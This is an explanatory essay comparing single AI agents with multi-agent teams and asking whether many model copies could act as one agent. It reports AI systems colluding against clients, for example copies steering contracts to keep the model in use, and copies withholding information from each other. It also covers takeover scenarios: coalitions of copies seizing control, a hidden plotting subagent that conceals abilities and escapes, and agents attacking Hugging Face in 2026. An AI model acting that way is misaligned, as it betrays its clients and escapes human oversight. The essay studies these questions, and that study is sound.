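Many reported gains from teams of agents come from comparing the team with a single quick answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses experiments by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among five answers, with no discussion, was right 74.7% of the time and used less computation than the debate.

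The same audit covers nine studies. On average, teams scored 4.2 points below single-agent systems that could sample several answers or had a matched budget. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single agent that gave one quick answer. In 53 of these, the team no longer scored higher once the single agent could also sample several answers.

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more tightly by giving a single agent and each of five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens. They tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent came first, or was statistically tied with the best team, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too small for either to reason usefully. The questions were short and tested general knowledge, which suits a single agent because its context never fills up.

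### Long tasks and fresh contexts

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, offer an explanation of why other studies favour teams. As an agent works through a long task, its context fills with earlier steps and it makes more mistakes. A fresh agent avoids this but depends on a note from the previous one. In their model, division pays when

failures avoided by starting fresh > failures added by handovers

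The test used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on ledgers of up to 100 transactions. The model had to keep a running balance, and some entries cancelled or released earlier ones, identified only by number. A single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong while its context was under 2,000 tokens, and 71% once it passed 36,000. The test compared this agent with a chain of agents that each handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next.

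| Transactions in the ledger | One agent reached the right balance | Chain of agents reached the right balance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

On the longest ledgers, both systems wrote about the same number of tokens, but the chain read only a tenth as many as the other system. The experiment tested only one small model on one task, and neither system was reliable. A model that handles long contexts better should be able to do longer tasks alone before dividing the work becomes worthwhile, so progress on long contexts could gradually remove the chain's advantage.

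The most impressive gain from dividing work among agents comes from a test in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) that places investors' transactions within long tables of prices. An expert designed a team with separate agents to extract and calculate each investor's figures. According to Anchan and Sen, this design raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost only 16% more. Six frameworks that automatically design teams added at most 6.6 points, at roughly two to five times the cost, and many of them amounted to repeated sampling. The older GPT-4o barely improved even with the expert's design.

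The gain therefore depended on both a capable model and someone who understood how to divide the task. If Sutton is right, models will learn to divide tasks themselves. One general model could then plan the work, start the other agents and combine their results.

### The theoretical case for specialists

*Position* claims that systems of specialists can learn exponentially more efficiently than a single model. Its argument depends on the number of dimensions in a problem, roughly the number of independent features that affect the answer. With *N* training examples and *D* dimensions, a single model's error shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−1/*D*</sup>. If the problem splits into *K* tasks with *d* dimensions each, the specialists' total error is about *K* × *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>.

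Suppose there are four tasks with five dimensions each, making 20 dimensions in all. Ignoring constants, the single learner would need 10<sup>20</sup> examples to reduce its error to 0.1, while the specialists would need about 10<sup>8</sup>.

A difference this large depends on the generous assumptions that the tasks have almost no features in common and that a router sends nearly every request to the right specialist. An appendix shows that the advantage shrinks as tasks overlap and vanishes when they overlap completely. Real tasks overlap a great deal, since legal, medical and financial work all require a model to read, reason and calculate.

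The comparison also builds the problem's four-way split into the specialists but not into the single learner. The single learner therefore has to prepare for every combination of 20 features, although the data fall into four separate groups. A network that learned to recognise the groups could avoid most of that work. Mixture-of-experts models already do something similar by sending each input to a few of many sub-networks. *Position* cites their success as support for its premise, but that success is evidence for specialised parts inside one model.

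A second argument in *Position*, the "Average Trap", is that one set of parameters has to compromise between tasks whose best settings differ. But the paper elsewhere assumes models large enough to fit all their training data, and such a model might fit every task at once with little compromise. The paper reports no experiments, so its result is best read as describing when specialists should do well, which is when tasks have little in common and are easy to tell apart.

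### When routing stops paying

Dividing work by difficulty has a simpler economic case. A business can send every request to a cheap model first and pass on only the ones that model can't handle. Let *c* be the price of a cheap answer, *C* the price of an expensive one and *q* the share of requests passed on. Let *e* be the share of all requests on which the business accepts a wrong answer that the expensive model would have got right, and *H* the cost of each such mistake. Routing pays if

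*c* + *q* × *C* + *e* × *H* < *C*

and the error rate at which it stops paying is

*e* = ((1 − *q*) × *C* − *c*) / *H*

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per answer, an expensive one costs 20 cents, and the cheap model passes 20% of requests to the expensive one. The average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 cents per request, which is 15 cents less than using the expensive model every time. If each mistake costs $5 to fix, routing costs more than it saves once mistakes exceed 3% of all requests, or 3.75% of those the cheap model keeps.

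| Cost of one mistake | Break-even error rate | Break-even after both prices fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 30% | 3% |
| $5 | 3% | 0.3% |
| $50 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The last column matters because AI prices are falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. If both prices fall tenfold while mistakes cost the same, the saving per request drops from 15 cents to 1.5 cents. A company that translates product reviews might still route requests between models, but one that handles insurance claims might prefer to use the better model for everything. New, more expensive frontier models could widen the price gap again, at least for customers who need them.

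Routing also requires the cheap model, or a separate program, to recognise the requests it will get wrong. If the cheap model is confidently mistaken, the request never reaches the expensive one. Gao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 1.1 to 12% from a related scheme that passes requests between a single agent and a team of agents. The cheap and expensive models can both be general models of different sizes, so successful routing is evidence for using several models but provides little evidence about specialisation.

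### One model and 4,000 mathematics problems

OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 are strong evidence of what one general model can do. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which means the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

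For most of these problems, nobody had to divide the work among specialists. That counts against the view that research this difficult needs a purpose-built set of services. It also weakens one premise of patchwork AGI, that individual agents will remain too uneven in ability to do such work alone.

The results are weaker evidence about efficiency. A single prompt can start a lot of computation, including many parallel attempts, and no team of specialists worked on the same problems with the same budget. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check many of the proofs, whereas a drug programme depends on laboratories, patients and regulators.

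Nor do the results show that the model has the lasting goals of a unified agent.

### Why copies of one model are not specialised services

Most of the teams in these experiments consisted of copies of one model with different instructions, so their specialisation was superficial. When a single agent beats such a team, the result measures the overhead of coordination but doesn't show whether five models trained for different jobs would beat one model trained for all five. A fair test would have to count the cost of both training and use. Kim and colleagues leave teams of specially trained models to future work.

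One experiment combined stronger and weaker models in teams for web research. Mixed teams under an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model, while mixed teams of peers scored 2.0 points higher. The models differed mainly in general ability, so the results provide little evidence about specialists.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong and five copies vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. Now suppose that on half the questions all five copies are right or wrong together. By Anchan and Sen's formula, the majority will be wrong about 13% of the time, and adding more copies can't bring that below 10%.

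*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds multi-agent systems easiest to justify when the agents have different permissions, models, sensors or owners, or expertise that someone can verify independently. Even copies of one model can have different permissions. For example, a company could use one general model both as a purchasing agent that can't see the payroll and as a payroll agent that can't place orders. Each agent would have a bounded job, as Drexler recommends, but the surrounding software would impose the limits, so the company could remove them without retraining the model.

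## Would many AI systems act as one agent?

The number of agents depends on the goals the systems pursue, so counting models or running copies doesn't show how many there are. Suppose one copy of a model buys steel for a builder while another copy sells steel for a mill. If each gets the best price it can for its client, they behave as two agents, despite being the same program. They behave as one if both steer the contract towards something neither client asked for, such as a clause that keeps the model in use at both firms for ten years.

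A million copies of a model could act as one agent or as many, and so could a network of models from different companies. A single model could also contain something like several parties that disagree.

### The Kokotajlo–Barnett exchange

AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett argued about this in 2023, in the comments on Barnett's post updating Drexler's model for the age of foundation models. Barnett had credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Kokotajlo replied that AI was heading the other way, and that ChatGPT was already more unified than a reader of Drexler's report would have expected.

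Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was more general than earlier models but asked why that made it more unified. If a later GPT model took over the world, he expected millions of copies to do it by forming a coalition. Kokotajlo answered that people who worried about a single AI taking over had always assumed it would copy itself. He thought the important question was whether the copies would coordinate so well that they were better described as one big agent than as a society of agents.

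Kokotajlo gave several reasons to think that many AI systems would act as one agent. All copies of ChatGPT are identical, and OpenAI starts and stops them as demand changes. The copies share whatever values they have, and they share memories in the sense that every copy gets the same update when OpenAI retrains the model. People say a system is not a monolith to point out factions and power struggles inside it, and Kokotajlo thought ChatGPT had fewer of these than he did. He added that the field could have produced Drexler's world of modular services, but instead three big laboratories had three big models.

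Barnett accepted that identical copies weakened part of Drexler's account. But he argued that GPT-4 was a bounded service, as Drexler had described, though an unusually general one, and that it did not plot with other instances of itself to reach long-term goals. A prompt could also change a copy's values. Nobody had yet watched groups of GPT-4 instances try to coordinate, so it was speculative to say that they had no factions. General ability doesn't rule out a division of labour, since human assistants are generalists too and still divide work among themselves.

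Kokotajlo conceded that in 2023 models did not act as agents enough for factions to appear, but he doubted that different prompts would create lasting conflict. He expected goals to lie increasingly "in the weights", the numbers set during training, which every copy of a model shares. He argued that companies were trying to build values in, and that training might also instil unintended goals. He offered to bet on it. Barnett thought concrete forecasts might be worthwhile and admitted that the phrase "unified entity" had been ambiguous.

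Kokotajlo's evidence was mostly about how alike the copies are, whereas Barnett wanted evidence that they act together. These are separate properties, since identical thermostats have no joint plan, while the different players on a football team do.

### How an organisation can have aims its members lack

Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) asks when an organisation counts as an agent in its own right. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out List's definition, which requires an agent to have representations of how the world is, motivations about how it should be, and a capacity to act on both. This definition is fairly easy to meet. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that List and Pettit's standard example of an agent is a simple robot.

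A company can meet this definition and have aims that none of its members have. List and Pettit's argument for this starts from a problem with voting. Suppose three directors agree to launch a product only if demand is strong, the factory can cope and the product is legal, but each doubts a different condition.

| | Demand is strong | Factory can cope | Product is legal | Launch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
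| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on every question separately, the company will hold that all three conditions are met and still refuse to launch. To be consistent, it needs a rule that lets some votes determine the outcome of others. If the votes on the conditions are binding, for example, the company launches a product that every director opposes. Over the years, a company that stays consistent this way can build up commitments that nobody could infer from its members' opinions.

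List argues that firms, courts and states have agency of their own, because we can't make sense of what they do without treating them as goal-directed. Some philosophers in the 1960s thought that a collective's agency was only the sum of its members'. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies List's reasoning to machines, since the definition of an agent doesn't depend on whether it is made of people or electronics.

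Suppose AI services replace everyone in the firm, as four systems took over the chief executive's planning in Carlsmith's example. The firm's forecasts represent the world, its profit target gives it a motivation, and its contracts and payments affect the world. The firm can therefore be an agent with lasting goals, even if each service has only a bounded task. It remains the same agent when its owner replaces the service that sets prices.

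Corporations already fit much of this description. *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) calls them intelligent agents that share the planet with individual people. Evans and colleagues observe that no member can fully control a corporation, but employees impose some limits because they can object, resign or talk to a journalist. A pricing service does none of these things unless someone designs it to.

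### When treating a group as one agent predicts what it does

List's reply suggests testing whether the assumption of a single agent predicts the group's behaviour. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalise this test mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent if a model with one rational decision-maker predicts the members' joint actions, including how they act after someone changes their preferences or circumstances. Predicting the response to such changes matters because almost any model can be made to fit a group's past behaviour.

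They tried the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. The citizens of each country vote on how much it may pollute. The researchers then pretended that each country was a single agent with this utility function:

utility = *A* × *q* − *B* × *q*² − *D* × *Q*²

Here *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world total. *A*, *B* and *D* set how much the country gains from polluting and how much the world total harms it. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and compared the predictions with the new votes. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay the same.

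| How each country decides | Prediction error, country as one agent | Prediction error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating the country as one agent removed about 90% of the error under the first two rules but increased it under the third. The citizens were equally alike in all three cases, so the difference came from the rule that combined their votes. This was a simulation with utility functions chosen for convenience, but it suggests that a network's rules can matter as much as its members.

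A common design in reinforcement learning shows the same thing on a small scale. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict the true reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair behaves as one agent trying to maximise the reward, even though neither part is trying to do so. They also prove that, under certain conditions, no meaningful collective agent can emerge from members whose policies never respond to changes elsewhere in the system.

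### How far prompts change a model's values

Barnett's point about prompts is now easier to check. *Utility Engineering* found that a model's preferences survived rewording and translation, but it didn't vary the model's task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all, and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

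In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the better "vibes" and which is more democratic. Changing the writing task significantly changed a model's choices in 37% of the comparisons between tasks. Choices changed least often for Llama-3.1-8B, the least capable model (15 of 60 comparisons), and most often for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (33 of 60). In a second experiment, with 50 possible events, the broad order of preferences held steady, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. With a shift of that size, a model that would trade ten lives in one region for one in another would instead trade about four, or about 25.

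This evidence partly supports both men. Copies with different jobs make different trade-offs, and the most capable model tested was the most sensitive to its job, which counts against Kokotajlo's expectation that prompts would matter less. But the broad order was stable, as he would expect if the values were in the weights. A model may also write what suits a Reddit post without adopting a Reddit user's aims, much as a speechwriter does. Copies also have no obvious reason to form factions over a disagreement about which country is cooler.

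Models from different developers have less in common. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared the values that models displayed across many scenarios. The values of two Claude models were moderately correlated, as were those of two GPT models, while those of Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were hardly correlated.

### Shared mistakes across developers

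Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs.

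The resemblance makes a panel of models much less useful than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes is roughly:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

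Nine AI judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three sets of questions. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the AI judges' apparent errors may come from a shared way of reading English that differs from how humans read it.

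Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models from five families. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

chance that both accept a false claim = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

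In readings of the models' internal activity, errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the formula predicts that both models in a pair will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time if they come from one family and 8.2% if they come from different families. The researchers measured a smaller gap, 9.8% against 8.9%, and mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs under a second way of reading the activity. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from a different family.

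Separate AI systems that make the same mistakes can act like one system, even without a shared goal. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor fits for the job, so not all of the agreement was error. But for a rejected applicant, the effect would be close to having one employer decide all 20 applications.

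Evidence on open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that more than 70 models gave very similar answers to questions with many good answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. They found that some similarity remained after a stricter comparison, and that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

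### Whether copies cooperate

Similarity could still help copies work together without communicating. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that two perfect reasoners in the same position must make the same choice, so they should cooperate, because each gets more if both cooperate than if both defect. He called this idea superrationality, and *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) develops it.

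Programs can get the same result by checking each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates only with a program identical to itself, so one changed character would end the cooperation. Copies of a language model have identical weights but usually different prompts, so neither argument guarantees that they will cooperate.

Similarity does help models choose the same answer in simple matching games. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, using questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players succeed in these games by giving the same answer. Models matched each other more often than people did when told only to pick an answer. When the instructions told players to coordinate, the models' lead narrowed, and people in Nottingham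 did clearly better than the models. Models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups, and extra reasoning didn't help. The matching seems to come more from similar habits than from skill at working together.

Cooperation over many steps is a harder test, and copies often fail it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of one model in a simulated workplace for 20 rounds. Each copy had its own tasks and needed information that other copies held. Sharing carried no penalty, and the researchers told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks by always asking, sharing and submitting.

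| Model | Share of that total | With requests automated | With sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The last two columns show whether copies of a model were unable to do the work or unwilling to share information. Copies of o3 were able to do it, since they completed nearly everything when the researchers' software handled all the sharing. When the software handled only the requests, they still failed because they withheld information that other copies asked for. General ability did not predict the results across the eight models tested. A small bonus for sharing greatly improved cooperation among the models that had withheld information.

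This is good evidence that identical weights are not enough to make copies cooperate. The copies of o3 had the same training and an explicit common goal but still behaved like rivals, perhaps because the game recorded each one's revenue separately. Copies of Gemini did cooperate well, so the outcome depends on how a company trains its model. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Other games also give mixed results. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in games where players pay into a shared pot, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies by developer and generation.

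### Two million agents on one network

Evans and colleagues saw an early sign of collective agency in Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether its population of more than two million could do anything its best members couldn't. They planted agents that looked like ordinary users and posted three kinds of problem.

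| Problem | Posts | Posts with no reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer on 4 of 35 posts |
| Easy sums, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Counting on from the last number | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies correct |

On the 35 exam questions that drew comments, GPT-5.2 got five right working alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven right working alone. The discussions, each read as a whole, gave only three right answers, so discussion added nothing to what individual commenters knew. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. Across the wider platform, conversations rarely went beyond a single reply.

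The agents that tried the easy sums almost always combined the scattered facts correctly, so the main problem was that so few took part. Nobody had given Moltbook's agents a common task or a reason to answer strangers' questions. The results show that having many agents isn't enough to produce collective ability, but they are weak evidence about a million agents in a company with managers, budgets and deadlines. Collective ability also differs from agency, because a group could pursue one goal incompetently, or solve hard problems together and then go back to its members' separate aims.

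### Debate inside a single answer

A single model's reasoning can also be divided. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind Evans and colleagues' claim that reasoning is social. It compares the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems with that of similar models without reasoning training. Allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. In one chemistry problem, a language model acting as judge identified five distinct voices, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions. The same judge was fairly good at estimating the number of speakers in human debates with the names removed.

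To test whether the debate helped the model reach correct answers, the researchers used a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to conversational surprise, as in "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the reasoning contained more questions and more conflict between viewpoints. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

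The voices disagree about which answer is right, whereas factions would need conflicting aims that outlast the answer.

### What would show that a population had become one agent

Similar behaviour doesn't show that AI systems are acting as one agent, because it could come from similar training. A better test is to change the situation so that a common goal would require different systems to do different things. In the steel example, suppose the mill has already agreed to keep the model for ten years. Two copies with the same habit would both keep pushing for the clause, while copies acting as one agent would stop pushing at the mill and concentrate on the builder.

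Sacrifice between copies would be further evidence that they act as one agent. For example, a copy might accept a worse price for its own client, and a lower score for itself, so that a copy elsewhere could succeed. The copies of o3 failed to help each other even when helping required no sacrifice. Researchers would have to rule out that the copy had been instructed to help, since a service can follow such an instruction without having any goal of its own.

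If many AI systems acted as one agent, outsiders should also find it hard to exploit inconsistencies between them. If one copy sells a part for less than another pays for it, a trader can profit by buying from the first and selling to the second. Agents working for two different clients may reasonably let this continue, but copies that share a single set of preferences would have a reason to stop it, even if no client complained.

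The aim would also have to survive when someone replaces members, rewrites their prompts or restarts them. Cutting off communication between members would then help to locate the aim. If separated copies kept pursuing it, it would probably lie in their weights, as Kokotajlo expected, and developers would have to retrain the model. If the joint behaviour stopped, the aim would depend on the organisation, as in the automated firm, and changing the organisation's rules might be enough.

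The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 come closest to meeting these conditions, because hundreds of them adopted one goal that no human had given them. To tell whether they had become one agent, investigators would need to know whether the agents divided the work according to what the attack required, and whether they would have continued if someone had deleted the message that started it.

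## How earlier forecasts compare with the AI that was built

People who favoured each picture of transformative AI wrote down what they expected to happen along the way, and companies have since built enough AI to check some of those expectations. Nobody can yet observe whether a very capable population of AI systems acts as one agent.

### What each picture led people to expect

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build a superintelligent system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it take control of the world. For now, people can check only whether one developer pulls far ahead of the others.

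Yudkowsky told a more detailed story in a 2017 Facebook comment. A company trains a research AI made of neural networks, some of which modify other parts of the system, and nobody can read its preferences. The developers see "a lot of false alarms and suggested or attempted misbehavior" and patch each problem. As they enlarge the system, it develops "a little agent inside plotting", which hides some of its abilities and eventually escapes their control.

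In his 2019 report, Drexler expected many loosely connected tools to speed up AI research, with people's work shifting "from technical implementation to general task description and performance evaluation". He thought it "difficult to imagine what 'single-system generalization' could even mean" across the full range of human knowledge, and found it hard to picture developers treating all of medical research as one task for one generic system. He also thought the practical incentives to build AGI agents were "surprisingly weak".

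Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of brain emulations, or "ems". According to the publisher's description, many people think "the first truly smart robots will be brain emulations". One reason Hanson expected other kinds of AI to take longer was that AI researchers he had asked typically said their own fields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in the previous twenty years. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

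### Barnett's revision of the services model

In 2023 Barnett argued that foundation models required a revised version of Drexler's model. He had come away from the 2019 report with the impression that developers would train a separate model for each job, starting with the jobs that were cheapest to automate. Automation would then spread slowly through the economy. A foundation model changes the costs, because developers pay for most of the training once and then adapt the result to each job:

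cost of separate models for *n* jobs = *n* × *C*

cost with a foundation model = *F* + *n* × *c*

In Barnett's example, a model built for a single job costs $1 trillion, while a foundation model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each job it is adapted to. The first job costs $1 trillion either way. A hundred jobs cost $100 trillion with separate models but about $1.1 trillion with a foundation model.

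Barnett concluded from this that automation could go quickly from almost nothing to almost everything, because one large investment pays for most of it. Hanson, by contrast, had expected many small innovations. Barnett also concluded that only a few companies could afford to train the best foundation models, and that a company using a hundred times less computing power than the leader would have almost no customers. He thought specialisation would survive mainly because large models are expensive to run. A company might want the most general model available as its chief executive, but a much smaller one would do for translation.

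Some readers replied that Barnett was correcting an impression of Drexler's work rather than what Drexler wrote. Drexler had argued that a translation system could use very broad knowledge of the world and still only translate, and he made no firm prediction about how many companies would lead. Barnett accepted that his description may not match what Drexler intended. The correction still matters for forecasting, because someone who expected thousands of separately trained systems would have been badly wrong about who builds AI and how quickly its abilities spread.

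### Few suppliers and more than a billion users

At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the strongest general models available to the public. In November, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

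This fits Barnett's prediction that a few companies would lead. But cheaper models still have a market. Artificial Analysis reported in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (2026) that Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on the same index, while its Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. Both are general models, so customers are choosing more by quality and price than by speciality.

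OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than before.

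So Barnett was right that one investment could produce abilities in many fields at once, but companies have not automated their work nearly as fast. A company has to reorganise its work around a model as well as adapt it. These figures fall well short of an industrial revolution, so any verdict on the three pictures applies to the period leading up to transformative AI, not to its arrival.

### How long a task an agent can finish

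METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise and then tested AI models on the same tasks. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A standard way to estimate this is to fit a curve:

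chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours completes half of all 40-hour tasks and 80% of ten-hour tasks.

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That month Cotra forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, judged her forecast much too conservative.

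METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and reported results on models that anyone can use. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about 11 months.

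The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the estimate were 40 hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

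Equal increases on the scale may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

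Models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer horizons support the expectation that AI would become autonomous, but they don't show that it has goals of its own. METR supplies the task, and the measurement ends when the model stops working on it. A service that takes a week to convert a large program to another language would also have a long horizon.

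### Research tasks at OpenAI and Epoch AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how the company's agents handled requests from its own researchers. In October 2026, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

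A model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 93% of three-hour tasks if β is 1, twice the share that OpenAI found. METR's tasks must make sense to an outsider, and METR can check many of the answers automatically. A request from a colleague may depend on the company's own code and on aims that nobody wrote down. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved. Either way, a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week.

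The agents still do a great deal of work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that in September the agents produced more than three days of research output for each day of human work. By November the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and some used up to $23,000 worth.

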